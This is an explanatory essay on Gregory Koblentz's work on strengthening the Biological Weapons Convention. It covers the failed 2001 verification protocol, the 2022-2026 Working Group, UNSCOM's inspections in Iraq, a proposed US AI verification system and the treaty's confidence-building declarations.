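# Gregory Koblentz on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention

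## The treaty, its missing institutions and Koblentz's work on it

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is a treaty that bans developing, producing, stockpiling and acquiring biological and toxin weapons. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA). The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited only the use of such weapons. *Biological weapons and health security threats*, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, counts 190 states parties (countries bound by the treaty) after Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025. Nearly every country has renounced these weapons, but no international body has the job of checking that they comply. Gregory Koblentz, a political scientist at George Mason University in Virginia, has written about that gap since the 2000s.

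### What the treaty requires

Under Article I, each state party undertakes never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The article also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. It does not expressly forbid using these weapons, but a review conference has since declared that their use would also breach the treaty, because nobody can use a weapon without first possessing it.

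Under the rule in Article I, known as the general purpose criterion, whether a stock of anthrax bacteria is lawful depends on what its owner wants it for, and on whether the strain and the amount fit that purpose. A laboratory that tests vaccines may keep a small culture, but it would be unlawful to keep tonnes of the same bacteria in a military store. The rule has remained useful because it doesn't rely on a list of forbidden germs. It covers even an organism that nobody had imagined in 1972, as soon as somebody makes it for a hostile purpose.

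It also makes compliance harder to check. Russia has proposed judging compliance by agreed lists of pathogens and equipment and by quantitative accounting of materials. Littlewood and Lentzos (2024), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, and most Western governments reject this on the grounds that the ban depends on purpose, not on particular items or amounts.

Article IV requires each state party to prohibit and prevent the banned activities on its own territory, through national laws and other measures. Article V commits states parties to consult one another and cooperate in solving any problems that arise. Article VI lets a state that believes another has broken the treaty complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate, though any of its five permanent members can veto a decision. Russia took accusations against the United States and Ukraine to the Council in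 2022, and the Council rejected them. In *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?*, Revill, Borrie and Lennane (2022) urged states parties to write proper procedures for Articles V and VI, including rules for bringing an allegation to the Council and then investigating a suspect facility.

Article X promises states parties the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful biology in return for giving up biological weapons. Many developing countries judge the treaty by how well richer members keep that promise, and they resent export controls that keep biotechnology from them. This dispute helped delay agreement in 2001 and was still delaying it in 2026.

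### Why there is no inspectorate

The Chemical Weapons Convention has an organization in The Hague that inspects chemical plants, while the BWC has only an Implementation Support Unit, which had a staff of three in 2022. The treaty has no means of verification, meaning agreed procedures such as declarations and inspections for judging whether a state meets its obligations. Governments drew it up during a brief period of Cold War detente, when Moscow refused on-site inspection in arms control generally. From 1986 they added a yearly exchange of information, the confidence-building measures (CBMs), but many states parties report patchily or not at all.

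After the 1991 Gulf War drew attention to Iraq's biological weapons program, the states parties returned to the question of verification and set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to look at possible measures. Revill and colleagues, two of whom took part in the later negotiations, describe what followed. VEREX assessed 21 measures and reported in September 1993 that combinations of them would strengthen the treaty, but admitted that some of the technology fell short. A Special Conference in 1994 then created the Ad Hoc Group to draft a legally binding protocol. The group held 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001, working on definitions, better CBMs, compliance measures and cooperation under Article X. By 2001 its draft still contained more than 1,000 pairs of square brackets, which mark disputed wording. That spring the chair, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, proposed his own compromise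 text.

Tóth's text would have required states to declare the facilities most useful to a would-be violator. Inspectors would have made "transparency visits" to randomly selected declared sites and "clarification visits" where a declaration raised questions. As a last resort, a state party could have requested a challenge investigation of another.

On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the text of the protocol and said that no changes could save it. The American negotiator gave the reasons in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (Mahley 2001). His main argument was that the protocol's inspections would not deter cheating. Plants that make chemical weapons precursors are few and recognizable, so inspectors can list and visit them all, and any undeclared plant is suspicious. But almost any biological facility of some size could switch to weapons work. Mahley put the number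 of relevant sites in the United States alone in the thousands, if not the tens of thousands, and said it kept changing. The protocol would therefore cover an almost random selection of facilities, and inspectors would visit a random sample of those, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat. He called this "twice-removed randomness". The United States had also considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even those would not yield accurate or complete information.

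Mahley then described the protocol's drawbacks. The United States had the largest declared program of biodefense (research and preparation to protect against biological attack), and he thought declarations broad enough to be useful would expose its secrets. Visits might reveal companies' production methods or capacity. Some delegations also wanted existing export control groups to dissolve once the protocol entered into force.

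Supporters of the protocol thought Mahley had applied the wrong test. In *Allergic Reaction*, an article written just before the formal rejection, Rosenberg pointed out that Washington called a treaty verifiable only if it could detect a violation, with high confidence, before the violation became a military threat. The protocol was meant to raise or dispel suspicions so that intelligence agencies knew where to look, and nobody had promised that it would meet Washington's standard. A government that wanted to hide a weapons program inside a commercial plant would have to declare the plant and risk a visit, or move the work to a secret site, which is harder to run and dangerous to be caught with. Rosenberg could quote Mahley's own statement to Congress in September 2000 that the American aim was greater transparency, which could complicate cheating.

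She also replied that officials were complaining the text was weak after American negotiators had insisted on loopholes for biodefense sites and a ban on sampling during visits. On trade secrets, she said that other countries had reported on 12 trial visits and concluded each time that inspectors could do useful work without exposing confidential information. The export provisions, she said, were guidelines that left each state full discretion.

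The following month, three British academics published a point-by-point rebuttal, *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001). They noted that statements on behalf of more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states had backed Tóth's text as the basis for a final decision, and that the United States had itself proposed a mandatory regime with short-notice on-site measures in 1994. They gave most importance to comparing the protocol with the existing treaty, which provided for no visits and allowed a suspect facility to be investigated only through the Security Council.

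Mahley's arithmetic is sounder than the conclusion he drew from it. Pearson and colleagues expected a typical developed country to declare only tens of facilities, which they considered a virtue because it kept the burden light. But Mahley's figure was tens of thousands, so the protocol would have left a great deal unseen. None of the replies establishes that it would have caught a careful violator, but a measure can be worth having even if it wouldn't. The American case for rejecting the protocol outright depended on the claim that the harm from secrets lost during visits would outweigh the benefits. The trial visits are evidence against that claim, though the United States contributed no official report of a trial of its own.

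It is also unclear whether American support would have produced a treaty. In May 2001, China, Iran, Pakistan and four other states had asked to return to the bracketed draft. Revill and colleagues write that other major powers shared some U.S. concerns and that the group was still some way from agreement when it collapsed. They doubt that the text would have done much to increase confidence in compliance in the years since. Dando and Whitby (2025), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*, are more critical and regard the two decades after the collapse as wasted.

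### The Working Group

Formal talks on verification did not resume for 21 years. They returned in December 2022 at the Ninth Review Conference; review conferences are the meetings, held about every five years, at which states parties assess the treaty and agree on further steps by consensus. This one set up a Working Group to find and develop "specific and effective measures" for strengthening the treaty, possibly with legally binding ones among them. Its seven areas are:

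- international cooperation under Article X
- scientific and technological developments
- confidence-building and transparency
- compliance and verification
- national implementation
- assistance to states that suffer a biological attack, under Article VII
- organization and finance

The group also had to design two standing bodies, one to review new science and one to promote cooperation. It received 60 working days over four years and at first set aside ten of them for compliance and verification.

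Littlewood and Lentzos sort the participants into three camps. China, Iran and Russia want a single legally binding agreement on the model of the 1990s. The United States, Britain and the European Union prefer to gradually build up existing measures, some of which could become binding. A large and mixed middle group will accept whatever works.

The mandate, as reproduced in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), requires the group to adopt its report by consensus and then send it to the Tenth Review Conference, or to an earlier Special Conference if states request one. A single delegation can therefore block the report. Agreement on individual paragraphs is provisional and lapses if the group does not adopt the whole report.

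The group missed its first deadline. Its December 2025 session ended without a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) by Richard Guthrie, who has reported on BWC meetings since 2006. The chair, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, added a session in February 2026, which made only modest progress.

The ninth session, from 17 to 21 August 2026, began badly. Meyer expected the formal meeting to quickly confirm many paragraphs that delegations had already settled in informal talks. But according to Guthrie's account in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a delegation objected to the first one. Meyer sent everyone home early that day and told them to think about whether they wanted to be serious. Small groups then made more progress, and by the end of the week delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent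 of the text.

The remainder included some of the hardest questions. Delegations disagreed over whether the new bodies should work by consensus, how much authority the annual Meeting of States Parties should have over them, and whether future verification arrangements might be legally binding. Importing countries wanted a way to challenge refused export licences, while exporters insisted on their sovereign right to refuse them. Guthrie names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions, but the United States also objected in August. It questioned the "legally binding" language and opposed letting donors outside the treaty, such as the European Union, contribute to a cooperation fund. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

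The tenth and last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish the report. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres opened with an appeal to delegations to reach consensus that week. The Meeting of States Parties, scheduled for 14 to 16 December, is due to set the dates of the Tenth Review Conference in 2027. Meyer warned in August that decisions the 2027 conference could not put into effect at once might have to wait for the next one, in 2032.

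### Koblentz and the case for repair

Koblentz received his doctorate in political science from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2004, joined George Mason in 2007 and has directed its biodefense graduate program since 2015. His book *Living Weapons* (2009) covers biological weapons and international security, particularly what he calls the multiuse dilemma, the overlap between the equipment, materials and knowledge used for weapons, for defense and for civilian biology. In 2011 he and Marie Isabelle Chevrier published an article on modernizing the confidence-building measures. In 2016, the year of the Eighth Review Conference, he and Filippa Lentzos wrote a paper on the risks and trade-offs of biodefense research and a short article calling for the treaty to be modernized. He has been a member of the Scientists Working Group at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation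 in Washington since 2005, though the group's positions are not necessarily his own.

Koblentz's main claim about the BWC is that it is worth repairing. *Living Weapons* closes with six recommendations, which Sprinkel (2015), reviewing the book for Lawfare, lists in this order: strengthen defenses against natural and man-made disease, make defensive and multiuse work more transparent, improve intelligence and forensics, enhance cooperative nonproliferation programs, revitalize the Biological Weapons Convention, and reinforce the norm against these weapons. The treaty is thus one tool among several. Sprinkel complained that the book treats all six almost as an afterthought, and the review suggests that Koblentz gave little detail in 2009 about how to revitalize the treaty. Koblentz is unlikely to have meant a return to the protocol, since he doubts in the book that an international organization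 could repeat across many countries what UN inspectors achieved in Iraq.

A 2022 article that Koblentz co-authored, excerpted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, calls the treaty "remarkably durable" because its broad scope still covers genome editing and other techniques its drafters could not have foreseen. But it describes the mechanisms for keeping the treaty up to date as "no longer fit for purpose", and advises willing countries to explore "minilateral" strategies, meaning cooperation in smaller groups. In remarks to the news site UnHerd that the Center reproduced, Koblentz still saw a role for the treaty's full membership. He called for more thorough discussion of what science and politics now allow, and said that American willingness to hold expert-level talks on transparency and compliance would be "so useful".

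## Why compliance is hard to verify

Koblentz worries that even inside the right building, inspectors might be unable to tell what it is for. This is a more basic problem than the one Mahley raised in 2001, that inspectors would visit too few of the places that mattered. Koblentz made the argument in *Pathogens as Weapons* (2004), while he was a doctoral candidate, and expanded it in *Living Weapons*.

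### Koblentz's argument

Koblentz's argument begins with the multiuse dilemma. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and its operators need much the same training for either. Koblentz wrote in 2004 that the capabilities for researching, producing and testing biological weapons are "virtually identical" to those of defensive programs and civilian industry. These capabilities are also cheap. In 1999 an American defense agency spent $1.6 million on a small plant that could have produced biological agents, while plants that make nuclear bomb material cost hundreds of millions. The *New York Times* revealed the plant in 2001, along with tests of Soviet-designed bomblets and a project to engineer a strain of anthrax. The agencies involved called all of this work defensive and lawful, but Koblentz noted that the combination of capabilities and secrecy made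 people at home and abroad doubt the American commitment to the treaty.

Koblentz also argues that an offensive program leaves few distinctive signs that outsiders can detect. With modern biotechnology, a state does not need the large dedicated plants, bulk stocks of agent or filled munitions that would give inspectors clear evidence of a violation. If others discover the state working with dangerous pathogens or spraying them as aerosols, it can describe the work as biodefense, which the treaty allows.

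States also have strong reasons to hide biological weapons programs. In an introduction to his book for the website Rorotoko, Koblentz (2009) called these reasons legal, normative and strategic. The treaty makes a weapons program unlawful and its discovery more politically damaging. Long before the treaty, governments had a motive to hide their programs because the use of disease in war was widely abhorred. The strategic reason is that biological weapons depend on surprise, since a defender who knows which agent to expect can prepare the right vaccine or antibiotic.

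Innocent states have the military and commercial secrets that worried Mahley, and any rules that protect them will also protect a violator. In the 1990s, Russian officials visited two Pfizer sites under an arrangement with the United States and Britain. David Kelly, a British weapons inspector, later wrote that the company's "intensely negative reaction" contributed to the American rejection of the protocol, UnHerd (2022) reported.

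Secrecy can also keep a country's own leaders from knowing whether it is complying. In May 1990 Mikhail Gorbachev secretly ordered Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization at the center of the Soviet program, to stop its weapons work. According to Koblentz, Biopreparat's head, General Yury Kalinin, got a loophole into the decree and then withheld the text from the institutes that were supposed to follow it. Gorbachev could therefore have sincerely but wrongly declared that summer that the work had ended.

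Koblentz concludes that inspectors and intelligence agencies can miss real programs and imagine nonexistent ones. During the Second World War, the Allies greatly exaggerated the German biological threat, even though Hitler had forbidden offensive work. The American military also grossly underestimated Japan's program. Western governments underestimated the Soviet program until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. British and American intelligence then doubled their estimates of the number of Soviet facilities. Koblentz believes that a full assessment needs evidence of intent, which only insiders like Pasechnik can supply.

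Supporters of inspections argue that even a small chance of detection will deter a state with much to lose. Koblentz replies that they are assuming biological weapons have little military use. Most states are content to go without them, but a few that want to overturn the existing order may think them worth the risk. That is a good reason not to count on inspections to stop the most determined governments, but inspections might still be worth having because they could dissuade a government that was only half interested.

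### What UNSCOM found in Iraq

Iraq is the best test of the argument, because inspectors there had powers that no arms control treaty has granted. Security Council Resolution 687, which set the terms of the 1991 ceasefire, required Iraq to declare and give up its biological weapons and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to ensure that it did. Inspectors could visit any site they chose, declared or not. A later resolution demanded immediate and unrestricted access to buildings, records and vehicles. UNSCOM also flew over the country, took samples and questioned staff. Resolution 715 added long-term monitoring, backed by controls on imports and exports, as MERIP's *A Case for Concern, Not a Case for War* (2003) describes.

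Iraq at first declared that it had no biological weapons program. When the first biological inspection team arrived in August 1991, officials admitted to some military research but called it defensive. Their main production plant was at al-Hakam, in the desert southwest of Baghdad. American intelligence had failed to identify it before the war, so nobody had bombed it. Iraqi officials told visiting inspectors that it was a civilian plant making animal feed.

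UNSCOM exposed flaws in Iraq's account by using suppliers' records, which showed that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient used to grow bacteria, in 1988. Iraqi hospitals needed only a tiny fraction of that, and officials could not account for some 17 tonnes. When inspectors caught contradictions, the Iraqis usually blamed somebody's drunkenness or stupidity, and some explanations were so implausible that both sides laughed. In April 1995 UNSCOM told the Security Council that Iraq had very likely bought the missing material for a weapons program. On 1 July Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin at al-Hakam, but denied putting them into weapons.

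That denial lasted about six weeks. In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of his weapons programs, defected to Jordan. Iraq feared what he would reveal, so it admitted filling more than 150 bombs and 25 missile warheads, and led UNSCOM to a chicken farm where it had stored boxes of weapons documents. The defection exposed the weapons, but the inspectors had already forced Iraq to admit production. In 1996 they supervised the demolition of al-Hakam.

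Iraq said it had secretly destroyed its biological weapons in 1991, but it had few records to prove this or to show how much agent it had made. It submitted new declarations, each of which it called full, final and complete. UNSCOM, the UN inspection commission, reported in October 1997 that the latest was not credible, and a panel of outside experts agreed. The quantities were still in dispute when the inspectors left in December 1998.

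### The false alarm of 2003

Where evidence was missing, American intelligence reached the wrong conclusion. In October 2002 the CIA judged that Iraq held stocks of biological agents and had an active program that was larger and more advanced than in 1991. Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council in February 2003 that there could be "no doubt that Saddam Hussein has biological weapons". After the invasion, investigators found neither stocks nor a program, and Koblentz writes that "every single U.S. allegation regarding Iraqi biological weapon activities was wrong".

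Two trailers that American forces found in Iraq illustrate the multiuse dilemma. They resembled the mobile germ factories described before the war, and in May 2003 the CIA called them the strongest evidence yet of a hidden biological weapons program. The State Department's intelligence bureau, engineers from the Defense Intelligence Agency and British weapons experts disagreed. The leading alternative explanation was that the trailers made hydrogen for the artillery's weather balloons. Within months, Koblentz cited the trailers as proof of how ambiguous such equipment is, even when analysts can examine it directly.

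In a 2018 article that draws on captured Iraqi records and interviews with former UNSCOM staff, Koblentz argues that Saddam obstructed the inspectors to protect himself, even though he had little left to hide. By the late 1990s UNSCOM was searching for the organizations that did the hiding, and these included the security services that kept Saddam alive. His fear for his safety had some basis, since the CIA had backed attempts to overthrow him and American officials acknowledged in 1999 that they had collected intelligence through UNSCOM. The usual explanation is instead that Saddam wanted his enemies to suspect he still had weapons, a strategy known as "deterrence by doubt".

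Both motives may have been at work, and a ruler's reasons are hard to recover from an archive. But Koblentz's account extends his earlier argument, because it means a state's behavior under inspection can be as ambiguous as its equipment. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) describes how American analysts treated Iraqi evasion as evidence of weapons, when years of inspections had largely disarmed the country. MERIP had argued just before the war that inspections had kept Iraq's capacity acceptably low, and on that point it was more accurate than the CIA.

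### Could a treaty body do the same?

Koblentz writes in *Living Weapons* that the conditions behind UNSCOM's success "are not readily generalizable to the verification of the BWC". Moodie's *Science and Politics, People and Process*, a review of that book and Amy Smithson's *Germ Gambits* (2011), lists those conditions. The Security Council backed the inspectors with the most comprehensive sanctions it had ever imposed and kept them in place to force Iraq to cooperate. Military action could resume at any time. Iraq had to make exhaustive declarations, and UNSCOM had broader powers than a large multilateral negotiation would grant.

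Smithson, an American specialist in chemical and biological weapons, interviewed the inspectors and drew the opposite lesson. They began with sketchy intelligence and no handbook and faced organized deception, but still exposed the cover story, helped by a couple of lucky breaks. She argues that this disproves the "platitude" that the treaty is inherently unverifiable. Some of the inspectors thought their methods would work elsewhere, but a senior colleague found it "extremely doubtful" that any inspection regime could succeed.

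Smithson is more convincing on the technical question. Iraq's program left evidence in the form of tonnes of growth medium with no civilian use, which people who knew how much hospitals consume could recognize. Koblentz's second premise is therefore too strong for a program of that size, though a smaller and more modern one might leave much less evidence. But Smithson's own book supports Koblentz on the politics. Moodie notes that it describes how the inspectors achieved less once the Security Council's support waned. He adds that governments often prefer not to act even on strong evidence of a violation, because acting would damage their other interests with the violator.

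UNSCOM exposed Iraq's biological weapons program but, despite almost unlimited access to the country for more than seven years, could not establish that Iraq had disarmed. That failure may matter even more for a treaty, because BWC inspectors would spend most of their time in countries with nothing to hide, where their main job would be to prove compliance. Inspections still have value, since pressure from UNSCOM's inspectors seems to have achieved a good deal before they had found anything. After the invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had probably destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, years before UNSCOM exposed the program.

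### Reassurance without a verdict

In 2004 Koblentz called for a major research program on techniques for investigating suspected violations, either case by case or within a verification system. In 2022 he welcomed expert-level talks on a more modest subject, which he described to UnHerd as "transparency and compliance reassurance". Bonnie Jenkins, a US Under Secretary of State, had just told the review conference that the United States was ready to explore possible measures, including verification.

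Koblentz did not define reassurance in those remarks, but the usual distinction is that verification requires somebody to judge whether a state is complying, while reassurance does not. A government offering reassurance explains an odd-looking laboratory or invites foreign experts to see it, and other governments draw their own conclusions. This fits Koblentz's diagnosis because it can reduce false alarms between states that are keeping to the treaty. It does far less to catch a state that is lying about its compliance, because that state will choose what visitors see.

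In *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention*, written for an expert group of the International Science Council, Zakaria and Naik (2025) define verification as the means of judging compliance, but they also describe it as a continuing "assurance/reassurance process". They would replace the yes-or-no verdict with a scale from full compliance to deliberate violation, so that a country that falls short because its institutions are weak would get help instead of an accusation. Governments would still have to accept being judged, because a designated body would rate each state, though states could appeal.

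New tools may make some judgments easier. Revill (2024), in *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance*, points to open-source research and to microbial forensics, which uses a microbe's characteristics to help trace its origin. He reports that the Working Group discussed them constructively for three days in December 2023. He also sees a gap between what is now technically possible and what governments will accept.

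### The American proposal for AI verification

President Donald Trump seemed to narrow that gap on 23 September 2025, when he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the treaty by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The United States, which had blocked the protocol in 2001, was now proposing verification. But Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject and did not explain what the system would examine or who would run it, and the White House published no plan. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a skeptical account by a longtime observer of the treaty's meetings, traces what happened next.

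The United States submitted no paper on its AI proposal to the Working Group's December 2025 session. Thomas DiNanno, the Under Secretary of State for arms control, presented it at a lunchtime side event on 15 December. He suggested that AI could help states fill in their annual declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He discussed verification only in his final paragraph, where he called for "new thinking" and did not mention AI. The speakers avoided a campaigner's questions about how such a system would be tested and how confidence in it would be maintained. Guthrie's reports on the first two days of the August 2026 session mention no American plan for AI. No detailed design appears to have followed by early December.

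The proposal's supporters mostly value it as a political signal. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit in Washington, said it was "welcome and timely" for a head of state to raise the subject. Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine, described a rare diplomatic opening between the United States and Russia, whose officials had called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, wanted diplomats to get Trump to follow through before his interest faded, even though no expert believes that AI can close the verification gap alone. The disappointing side event took place eleven days later.

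There is a reasonable technical case for a narrower tool. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* proposes a one-year voluntary pilot in which software would compare declarations with publications, patents, budgets and purchasing records. The software might flag a jump in orders for work on highly infectious pathogens, or a laboratory that abruptly stopped publishing. Iraq's growth medium was this kind of anomaly. Human analysts would check each lead, and the state concerned could reply before anyone took the matter further. But a system relying on public data would tend to flag open countries and overlook closed ones, since 74 of the 113 states that submitted declarations in 2025 kept them from the public.

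Koblentz does not appear to have commented publicly on the proposal. His premises do suggest a difficulty that better software would reduce but not remove, because lawful facilities vastly outnumber illicit ones. The author's own illustration, with invented numbers, shows how much this matters. Suppose that 5 of 10,000 biological facilities are illicit, and that a detector catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the rest. On average it will flag 4.75 illicit sites and 99.95 lawful ones, so the chance that a flagged site is illicit is

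4.75 ÷ (4.75 + 99.95) ≈ 0.045, or about 1 in 22.

The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 2,100 for even half of the flags to be correct. The assumed accuracy is already optimistic, because developers would have only a handful of known weapons programs to learn from, most of them decades old, and a violator would try to look ordinary.

Such a detector would still be useful for deciding where to look, because it would narrow 10,000 sites to about 105. If inspectors visited those sites and judged them with the same accuracy, and their errors were unrelated to the software's, they would be left with five or six suspects, of which four or five would be illicit. But the treaty doesn't provide for such visits, and the United States has opposed them since 2001, partly because it doubts that inspectors could be nearly that accurate.

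## Making states' biological work more open

The treaty's confidence-building measures (CBMs) are its only formal tool for making states' biological work more open. In 2011 Koblentz and Marie Isabelle Chevrier proposed redesigning them so that governments would report less on what their laboratories contain and more on who controls the work.

### The yearly declarations

The Second Review Conference created the CBMs in 1986 to "prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions" and to improve cooperation in peaceful biology. Experts worked out the details in 1987, and the Third Review Conference expanded the forms in 1991 to roughly their present shape. Each return covers the previous calendar year and is due by 15 April. UNODA's *Guide to Participating in the Confidence-Building Measures of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2015) lists six forms, the first in two parts.

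| Form | What governments report |
|---|---|
| A, part 1 | Laboratories with maximum containment, built for the most dangerous pathogens |
| A, part 2 | National biodefense research programs |
| B | Outbreaks of infectious disease and similar events caused by toxins |
| C | Publication of research results |
| E | Laws, regulations and other measures |
| F | Past offensive and defensive programs |
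| G | Vaccine production plants |

A cover sheet lets a government tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare" for each form. All states parties can read all the returns on a restricted website, but the public can read only those whose governments agree to make them public.

Governments disagree about whether they have to take part in the CBMs. The 1986 conference decided by consensus that states parties "are to implement" the measures, and the UN guide concludes that participation is required. But the CBMs are not in the treaty, and many governments treat them as voluntary.

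Thirty states submitted returns in 1987 and 71 in 2010, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *What reporting requirements do we need for the BWC?* (2011), an online debate among specialists. Only 14 of the 71 made theirs public. Participation first passed half of the membership in 2021 and reached a record 113 states in 2024. At least as many took part in 2025, but most still did not make their returns public.

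Daniel Feakes, the head of the treaty's Implementation Support Unit, told delegates in August 2025 that the recent growth was due largely to outreach, along with greater interest among governments (United Nations, 2025). Since 2022 his unit had trained 1,888 people from 145 states parties, and the number of states that had never submitted a return had fallen from 62 in 2020 to 35. Voluntary contributions paid for most of this work, and Feakes warned that the gains could reverse if the money stopped.

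### From hardware to software

Koblentz and Chevrier argued that the CBMs had not kept up with changes in science, health and security since the Cold War. The forms dealt mainly with state weapons programs and recorded the facilities and other capabilities that could serve such a program, which Koblentz and Chevrier called hardware. They wanted governments to report instead on software, meaning the political and legal institutions that govern how people develop and use those capabilities. They also wanted the CBMs to cover biological terrorism, laboratory accidents, pandemics and dual-use research, legitimate research whose results someone could also use to cause harm.

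Koblentz and Chevrier expected these changes to make the treaty matter to more governments. A country with no biodefense program and no advanced laboratories has little to report on the present forms, but it may worry a lot about epidemics. Two Kenyan contributors to the 2011 debate, Eucharia Kenya and Margaret Muturi, supported this view, reporting that governments in sub-Saharan Africa saw little relevance in the CBMs while they were struggling to provide food and health care. Koblentz and Chevrier hoped that broader forms would draw such states in, improve cooperation against every kind of biological risk and help the treaty toward universal membership.

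The proposal also fits Koblentz's multiuse dilemma. Foreign governments learn little from a list of fermenters, but knowing who may approve an experiment and who can stop it brings them somewhat closer to judging intent.

A hypothetical country has one maximum-containment laboratory, where scientists study the Ebola virus. Its government now gives the laboratory's name and location in part 1 of Form A, with a general description of the work. If some of that work is biodefense, it describes the program in part 2. In Form E it lists the relevant laws, but it does not have to explain how it enforces them.

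Under Koblentz and Chevrier's approach, the same government might also explain which agency licenses the laboratory, how often officials inspect it, who reviews an experiment that might make the virus spread more easily, and how managers vet staff and secure samples. It could report the year's accidents and what the laboratory changed afterwards. Foreign readers would learn far more about whether the laboratory is under control.

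They still would not know whether the country was complying. Good regulation is better evidence that a state is competent than that it is complying, because a government could answer all of those questions truthfully and run a weapons program somewhere else.

In the 2011 debate, the Hamburg Research Group for Biological Arms Control argued for narrower reporting that would be mandatory and verified. Its members feared that important facts would get lost among unimportant ones. They thought the treaty's main task was to prevent large weapons programs that could cause mass death, so they wanted governments to report on work that makes pathogens more suitable as weapons, on large production plants and on tests with aerosols. Under their proposal, a country without biotechnology could file a basic statement every five years.

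This disagreement is about what the forms are for. A government that suspects a rival of building weapons will learn more from the Hamburg list, while Koblentz and Chevrier's list is more useful to a government that wants help running its laboratories safely or wants to know whether its neighbor's are safe.

At the Seventh Review Conference, in December 2011, delegates revised part 1 of Form A and Form E, cut parts of Form B and abolished Form D, which had covered contacts between scientists. They added no form for accidents, terrorism or the oversight of dual-use research, and did not make the returns legally binding. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Scientist Working Group Statement to 2013 Biological Weapon Convention Meeting* (2013) dismissed the result as a "marginal make-over" and repeated the 2011 proposal almost word for word. Koblentz belonged to the group that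 issued the statement, which does not name him.

The group said greater relevance to members' needs was the "surest way to expand and deepen participation". But the number of returns rose by more than half between 2010 and 2024 while the forms barely changed, which suggests otherwise. Feakes attributes the increase mainly to training and outreach. The better argument for new forms is that they might have produced more useful returns.

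### Biodefense

Openness matters most in biodefense, because lawful defensive work can look much like a weapons program. Filippa Lentzos argued in the 2011 debate that the CBMs' main aim is transparency about biodefense. She worried less about outright violations than about fast-growing programs that might interpret the line between offense and defense too creatively.

She and Koblentz discussed this in *21st Century Biodefence* (2016). Secrecy can make a defensive program look suspicious, as it did with the American projects revealed in 2001, but a full account of the program would show an attacker which threats the country cannot yet counter. Reporting on software avoids part of this problem, since a government can explain who reviews its defensive experiments, and under what rules, without publishing the results.

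Some governments have gone further and let foreign experts in. France held a pilot peer review in Paris in December 2013, Germany received visitors at a military microbiology institute in Munich in 2016, and Georgia did the same at the Lugar Center, a public health laboratory, in 2018. Thirteen states, including the United States, backed such exercises in a 2016 working paper. Lentzos later treated them as a third, wholly voluntary source of evidence about compliance, alongside the legal duty to consult and the politically binding CBMs.

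Visits have not ended the suspicions. Russia had accused the Lugar Center of hosting American weapons work, and in August 2025 its delegation was still demanding a new form for reporting military biological activities that states carry out abroad. CBW Events reported that some states consider voluntary measures in general a distraction from verification, while others want to use them to test ideas for it.

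In 2021 Koblentz and Lentzos published a global map of maximum-containment laboratories, which they have since updated. They counted 59 that were operating, under construction or planned, and only about a quarter of the countries concerned scored high on biosafety and biosecurity. The map gives much of the same information as part 1 of Form A, but anybody can read it, and it can include a country that has never submitted a return. Two academics were able to compile this information, so governments add least when they only list their buildings. Like the form, though, the map can miss a good deal of dangerous work, because scientists can do it at lower levels of containment.

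### Reading and checking the returns

Declarations can build confidence only if other governments read them, and few seem to do so. At a workshop in late 2024, Feakes's unit asked officials responsible for their own countries' declarations how often they read those of other countries. Of the 60 or so who answered, 29 per cent never did, 30 per cent hardly ever did, and only 7 per cent did so regularly. Still, 77 per cent saw value in discussing the declarations collectively. Intelligence analysts in the same capitals may read more of them than these officials do.

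In *BWC confidence-building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University looked into the reasons. Between May 2023 and January 2024, they held 37 interviews with 53 people from 24 countries. Thirty-eight worked on or with national delegations and 15 were independent experts, among them Koblentz and Chevrier. Everyone spoke without attribution, so readers cannot trace any finding to either of them. The researchers coded the interviews under 73 headings and counted how often each came up.

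Of the study's 23 interviews with delegations, 17 were with states that submit returns regularly, and the published list of participants includes nobody from Russia, China or Iran. The study is therefore better evidence of how the CBMs work for states that use them than of why other states don't.

Many interviewees said that governments make little use of the returns, so officials see little reason to put effort into their own, and the poor returns that result give governments even less reason to read them. States may also write in any of six languages, which makes the problem worse. One interviewee recalled an estimate that translating everything would cost about $1 million a year, nearly half of the treaty's annual budget. In 2024 the support unit introduced automatic translation, but it works only on public returns because it relies on outside software. Returns that governments keep from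 the public are therefore harder for other governments to read.

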